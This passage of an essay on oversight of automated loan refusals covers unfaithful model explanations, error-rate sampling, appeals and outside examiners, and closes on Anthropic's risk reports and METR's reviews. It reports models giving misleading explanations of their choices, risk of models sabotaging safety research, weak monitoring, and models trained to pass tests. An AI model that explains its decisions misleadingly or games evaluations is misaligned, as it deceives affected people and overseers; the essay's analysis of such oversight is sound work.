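A model's own explanation was also more useful than a different model's explanation of the same answer. This suggests that models have some access to their own decision process, and it makes Palod's participants look even more mistaken in preferring an outsider's account.

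But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all the predicting models got the next case wrong. For the larger and newer models, the figure was about 6 to 9 per cent. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to have a car drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

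Each answer looks principled on its own, so someone who read only the first would have no reason to doubt it. This case was not typical, since the misleading explanations were more often about relevant facts such as education and occupation than about sex or race. But at a bank that sends 10,000 refusals a year, 6 per cent would still be 600 letters.

### People prefer real reasons, and that is not enough

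What a reason says affects how people respond to it. The German refusal letters did better with a reason about the applicant's own case than with an empty one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, people learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after informative explanations than after empty ones. Danry's participants found deceptive explanations of false headlines less convincing when the argument was logically invalid. These results count against the cynical reading of the copier experiment, that people will accept any "because".

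Specificity doesn't help the applicant much, because selective and false reasons can be specific too. "Your income is too low" is about her, but so is a false remark about her change of address, and neither contains a logical error she could catch. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and others in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones, as long as they saw them separately, as applicants always do.

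Chess players also find out that an explanation was bad when they fail the next puzzle, whereas an applicant who accepts a bad explanation of her refusal may never find out.

A bank that measures satisfaction could even make matters worse. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 100 of whom have an error like the woman's in their files, and tests two letters. The first names income as the reason, and the second also prints the figures in the applicant's file. Suppose each letter satisfies 60 per cent of those who see nothing wrong. The first satisfies 600 people. The second satisfies 540, because the 100 people with errors notice them and are angry. If the bank keeps the first letter because it scored higher, it won't receive the 100 complaints about real mistakes that the second would have prompted.

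## One lender's oversight plan with numbers

The bank that kept its more popular letter never learned how many of its refusals were wrong. Suppose another lender wants to know. Its software refuses 10,000 loan applications a year. (All the figures about this lender are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The lender sets up five kinds of oversight, each with a single job. The table shows how they handle several faults, including the error in the woman's file, which lists three years in her job instead of six.

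| Part of the plan | Its job | A fault it can bring to light | A fault it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reasons, with the recorded figures | Tell the applicant why the lender refused her | The 3 in her file, if she reads the letter | A rule that is unfair to people like her |
| Access to the whole file | Let her correct the data | A stranger's default that the letter did not mention | Correct data that the model misuses |
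| An appeal decided afresh | Weigh facts the model never had | A gap in employment that she spent studying | Any mistake in a refusal that nobody appeals |
| Random re-examination | Count the mistakes nobody reported | The 3 in the file of someone who gave up | A pattern in a small group |
| An outside examiner | Test the system and check the lender's own figures | A factor that excludes far more women than men | Most mistakes in single files |

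Each part of the plan has its own job, so the lender can judge that part by whether it does the job. A letter works if people with mistakes in their files notice the mistakes, whether or not they like the letter.

The employee who hears an appeal needs authority, time and evidence from outside the system. She should form a view from the applicant's documents before she sees the score, so that the score can't sway her. She should then read the system's reasons so that she can tell whether a new fact matters.

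### Counting the mistakes nobody reported

In the first year 500 people appeal, including some who only ask the lender to correct their file and score it again. The lender overturns 300 of these refusals. It learns little from the appeals about the 9,500 refusals that nobody appealed, just as one could not work out an error rate from the health insurers' appeal figures. So it picks 400 of the 9,500 at random, and staff check them against payslips, bank statements and the lender's own rules. They find that 32 of the 400, or 8 per cent, were wrong.

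Another 400 cases would have given a slightly different figure. With *p* as the share found wrong and *n* as the number of cases, the usual 95 per cent range is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.08 ± 0.027,

or about 5.3 to 10.7 per cent. If the lender drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges it calculated would contain the true rate.

That means an estimated 760 of the 9,500 refusals were wrong, with a range of 510 to 1,010. If the appeals were decided correctly, adding the 300 overturned refusals brings the total to about 1,060. People who appealed therefore exposed about 28 per cent of the mistakes, with a range of 23 to 37 per cent because of uncertainty in the sample.

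The estimate depends on which list the lender sampled. If it had drawn the 400 from all 10,000 refusals and found the same 32 wrong ones, the range would be 530 to 1,070 wrong refusals, and that would already include the 300.

A lender with a million refusals would get almost the same range from 400 cases, because precision depends mainly on sample size. But halving the width of the range takes four times as many cases.

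Each unappealed refusal has only about a one in 24 chance of being in the sample, so re-examination by itself helps few of the people affected. The lender can help many more by looking for the causes of the mistakes it finds. Suppose 20 of the 32 mistakes came from an old application form that cut off employment dates. The same fault probably caused about 475 of the 9,500 refusals, and the lender can find them by rescoring every application on that form.

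Missing documents could make the count unreliable. Someone who has since borrowed elsewhere has little reason to look for payslips for a lender that turned her down. If 80 of the 400 applicants never reply and staff find 32 mistakes among the rest, the error rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if the lender was right to refuse all 80, to 28 per cent, if it was wrong to refuse all 80. The lender could avoid this problem by collecting the documents with the application.

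Staff can check whether a refusal followed the lender's rules and used the right data, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. To learn whether its threshold is too strict, the lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants who narrowly failed and see who repays, though it would lose money on some of them.

### A group too small for the sample

Suppose people from one ethnic minority make up 5 per cent of refusals. A random sample of 400 refusals will contain about 20 of them. If staff find two mistakes among the 20, the group's observed error rate is 10 per cent, close to everyone else's. The lender has learned almost nothing about whether it makes mistakes twice as often with these applicants, because a sample of 20 would contain exactly two mistakes about 27 times in 100 if the group's true rate were 8 per cent, and about 21 times in 100 if it were 16 per cent.

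The lender could instead draw 200 cases from the group and 200 from everyone else. If staff found 32 mistakes in the first sample (16 per cent) and 15 in the second (7.5 per cent), the difference would be 8.5 percentage points, give or take 6.3, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The lender must not report these results as 47 mistakes in 400, or about 12 per cent, because the group fills half the sample and only a twentieth of the refusals. Weighted properly, the overall rate is

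0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 7.5 = 7.9 per cent.

This design makes the overall figure less precise. The margin of error grows from 2.7 points to 3.5 because only 200 cases now represent 95 per cent of the refusals. The lender also can't do this for every group at once, so it has to choose, perhaps by looking at which groups complain or which factors seem likely to affect some groups differently.

Even with a large sample from the group, staff won't discover that a rule works against the group, because they will find that each refusal followed the rule.

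### Testing the people who check

All these figures depend on staff who can recognise a mistake. The lender can test its staff with cases whose right answers it knows. It takes an application that it approved on accurate data, changes the six years of employment to three so that the system refuses it, and leaves the true employment record among the documents. It makes 50 such files and mixes them with 50 refusals that two experienced people have checked and found correct. Without the correct refusals, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

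Suppose the staff catch 40 of the 50 planted mistakes but also object to 2 of the 50 sound refusals. If they perform the same way on the real sample and *t* is the true share of wrong refusals, they will report

0.8*t* + 0.04(1 − *t*).

Setting this equal to the 8 per cent they reported gives *t* = 0.053, or 5.3 per cent. About 15 of the 32 refusals they called mistakes would then be sound. Because most refusals are sound, even a low rate of false alarms produces many false alarms.

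Two false alarms in 50 are too few to measure the rate well, so it would be rash to use them to correct the annual figures. It is simpler to have a second person check each refusal that the first one calls wrong, and the figure of 32 assumes that somebody did this. The second person removes false alarms but won't catch mistakes that the first one missed.

Planted mistakes also resemble the faults the lender has already thought of. Someone who spots a mistyped date may still overlook a university that acts as a proxy for gender. The 300 successful appeals are a good source of more varied test cases, provided the lender removes each applicant's letter pointing out the mistake. Reviewers should not know which files are tests.

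### Better letters and the same mistakes

Now suppose the lender pays its managers a bonus for satisfied applicants and few appeals. The managers hire someone to make the refusal letters warmer and easier to read. A year later, satisfaction has risen from 45 to 60 per cent, and appeals have fallen from 500 to 200. The managers collect their bonus, although the software makes as many mistakes as before.

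The table compares that year with one in which the lender did not change the letters but corrected its data. For simplicity, both years have 10,000 refusals.

| | First year | Second year, warmer letters | Second year, better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied applicants | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Appeals | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Refusals overturned | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Mistakes in a sample of 400 unappealed refusals | 32 | 38 | 12 |
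| Estimated wrong refusals in total | 1,060 | 1,050 | 410 |
| Share of these overturned on appeal | 28% | 11% | 29% |

The first three figures for the second year are the same whichever change the lender made, so a board that saw only those could not tell whether the lender had stopped making mistakes or was no longer hearing about them.

None of the experiments would justify predicting a fall as large as 500 appeals to 200, but some fall is realistic, since dismissed workers brought fewer claims when their employers had treated them well.

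The lender can detect the problem by tracking appeals alongside the error rate among refusals that nobody appealed. If both fall, the decisions have probably improved, but if only appeals fall, people may have become less able or willing to object.

The number of refusals overturned should appear next to the estimated number of wrong refusals. In the example, the share of mistakes found on appeal falls from 28 per cent (range 23 to 37) to 11 per cent (range 9 to 16). These ranges don't overlap, so the change is clearer than the rise from 32 to 38 mistakes in the sample, which could easily be chance.

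Before anyone re-examines the cases of the 400 people in the sample, the lender could also ask them how satisfied they are. It could later compare the answers of those it had wrongly refused with the rest. Only about 30 people would be in the wrongly refused group, so the lender would need several years of samples to tell whether satisfaction differed between the two groups.

Asking people whether a letter was clear and polite is still worthwhile, because a rude or confusing letter is a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when someone's pay depends on the answers.

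### Deadlines, remedies and a public register

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* has more detailed proposals for appeals. A company should publish short deadlines and should not treat its silence as a refusal. It should keep the people who hear appeals separate from the rest of the business and let applicants go on to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Reviewers should have guaranteed access to what they need, including material about the model, and should have to answer any substantial point the applicant makes.

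When an appeal succeeds, the company should reverse the decision and, where appropriate, compensate the applicant for any loss. Compensation matters for loans because the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere in the meantime. If the woman in the worked example took out her $160,000 loan from another lender at one percentage point more, the typing mistake would cost her about $1,600 in extra interest in the first year, which an apology and an offer of a new loan would not cover.

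The paper also proposes a public register of appeals, their results, and any resulting rule changes. People could request rule changes, and the lender would review recurring complaints by theme. If 40 applicants in a year proved that the old form had cut off their employment dates, the lender would have to show what it had done about the form.

The paper does not settle what should happen if the lender misses a deadline. Automatic approval would pressure the lender, but some people who can't repay would get loans. Sending late cases to an ombudsman at the lender's expense seems better, though the applicant would wait longer.

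A more basic objection is to the paper's aim of legitimacy, which it defines as a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. The paper describes this as a matter of "recognition, not metaphysical correctness". Its signs of success include people knowing where to find the rules and whom to petition, and being able to challenge decisions and "sometimes win". The lender in the example could easily show these signs, because 300 of the 500 people who appealed won, even though about 760 others would still have been wrongly refused.

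The paper describes evidence that it can take little to convince people a policy is legitimate. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) found that people in China thought policies more legitimate when they had a basis in law, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

In its defence, the paper treats legitimacy as an aim alongside good performance, not a substitute for it. It also warns against appeals that are only for show, citing the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on organisations that win deference with policies and review boards that change little in practice. The access it demands for reviewers would help them find real mistakes. But its argument that appeals held for show damage legitimacy applies mainly when people can see that they are for show.

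The lender could meet much of the objection by adding "an estimated 510 to 1,010 wrong refusals that nobody appealed" to the register, next to "300 refusals overturned on appeal".

### Cost, gaming and privacy

If each appeal takes two hours and each re-examination 45 minutes, the year's appeals and re-examinations take 1,300 hours in total, which is less than one full-time job. Re-examining all 10,000 refusals would take 7,500 hours. These times are guesses, and chasing employers for documents could easily double them. Stewart's estimate of $5 to $10 for a credit report dispute covers much simpler work.

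The harm to an applicant from delay can exceed the lender's expense for the review. A buyer can lose a house while the lender waits for a payslip, so the lender should handle simple corrections first. If the woman can prove her six years in the job, an employee can change one number and score her again the same day, without a full appeal.

Thoroughness and speed conflict in the other cases. A strict deadline encourages reviewers to agree with the system, because agreeing is quicker. The lender should report the share of planted mistakes its staff caught alongside the number of deadlines it met, so that rushing shows up in the figures.

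Telling applicants how the system works may also help some of them game it, as one of Binns and colleagues' participants feared. The danger depends on which factor they change. Borrowing less reduces the lender's risk, which is the rule's purpose, while inventing a higher income only makes the lender's data less accurate. The lender can check payslips for false incomes. It can also compare stated incomes with documented ones before and after it publishes the rule to see whether disclosure has led to more lying.

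The hardest factors to disclose are those that are easy to change and have no obvious connection with repayment, such as the time of day someone applies. If people learned that applications sent at night lose points, they would apply during the day instead, and the factor would stop predicting repayment. Yet an applicant refused for this reason has a strong claim to know it. If a lender can't reveal such a rule without making it useless, it should probably not use the rule.

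Oversight also requires data that a lender might otherwise delete or never collect. The lender has to keep refused applicants' documents long enough to draw the annual sample. Sampling by ethnic group requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity, which many applicants would not want a lender to know when it decides about them. The outside examiner could hold the ethnicity data and draw the sample instead. The lender's staff would then re-examine the files without knowing anyone's ethnicity, and the examiner would calculate the rates.

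The public register needs similar care. If it described a successful appeal by a newly qualified surgeon with one year of work history, readers in a small town could identify the surgeon. The lender can publish totals and reasons, and leave individual stories to applicants who agree to tell them.

### Trade secrets and the outside examiner

The lender may not want competitors to see its model, but an outside examiner can test it without publishing it. The examiner could run thousands of pairs of applications that differ in one respect, far more than the 50 tests Stewart would give a single applicant. It could also alter the factor named in a refusal letter to see whether the score changes, and repeat 40 of the lender's 400 re-examinations to see whether the staff had favored the lender.

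The examiner should choose its tests without telling the lender beforehand, or the lender could adjust the system to pass them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the same problem with AI companies' safety tests, where it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

A company that develops AI also has to decide how much of its evidence to publish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. In August 2026 it called this risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined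 the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards. The internal version included unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had reacted. After reading them, the reviewers considered the monitoring weaker, and the risk that models would sabotage safety research higher, than the public evidence suggested, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the review and did neither. METR had much greater access for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most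 informative.

The lender's public figures could mislead in the same way. Suppose it reports an 8 per cent error rate but does not disclose that 20 of the 32 mistakes came from one form the lender still uses. The rate is accurate, but a reader who knew about the form would expect the mistakes to continue. An examiner who had seen the files could disclose the problem with the form if the contract allowed it.

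Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that a company might prefer deep access for a few people to full publication because some of the information is commercially sensitive and some could help people who want to do harm. 春夏冬 reports that under the new arrangement METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove information in certain agreed categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. The lender could also let its examiner publish without approval, but give the final say on removals to a regulator, much as the CJEU lets an authority or court decide how much of a trade secret an applicant may see. The examiner should also be free to say whether the removals affected its conclusions.

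If the examiner publishes only a verdict, the public has to trust the examiner instead of the lender. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell demanding evaluators from friendly ones. In the lender's case, the examiner would publish how it chose its pairs of applications, how many it ran and how often the decision changed, which it could do without disclosing the exact weights.

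Such examinations can take a lot of work. 春夏冬 describes how SecureBio, which researches biological threats, reviewed the chemical and biological part of an earlier Anthropic report. SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. A credit model should be easier to examine, but the lender would still need staff with time to answer questions.

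The examiner's independence is a harder problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has close ties to Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Research on Meta's Oversight Board, cited in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, found that the board made the company more transparent but that its dependence on Meta could limit its access to data and its influence on Meta's later decisions. An examiner whom the lender hires, pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic thinks a shared fund or governments should eventually fund such work, but it pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, directly because neither kind of funding exists yet. A regulator could appoint the lender's examiner and charge the whole industry for the cost, so that no lender could end the arrangement after a bad report.
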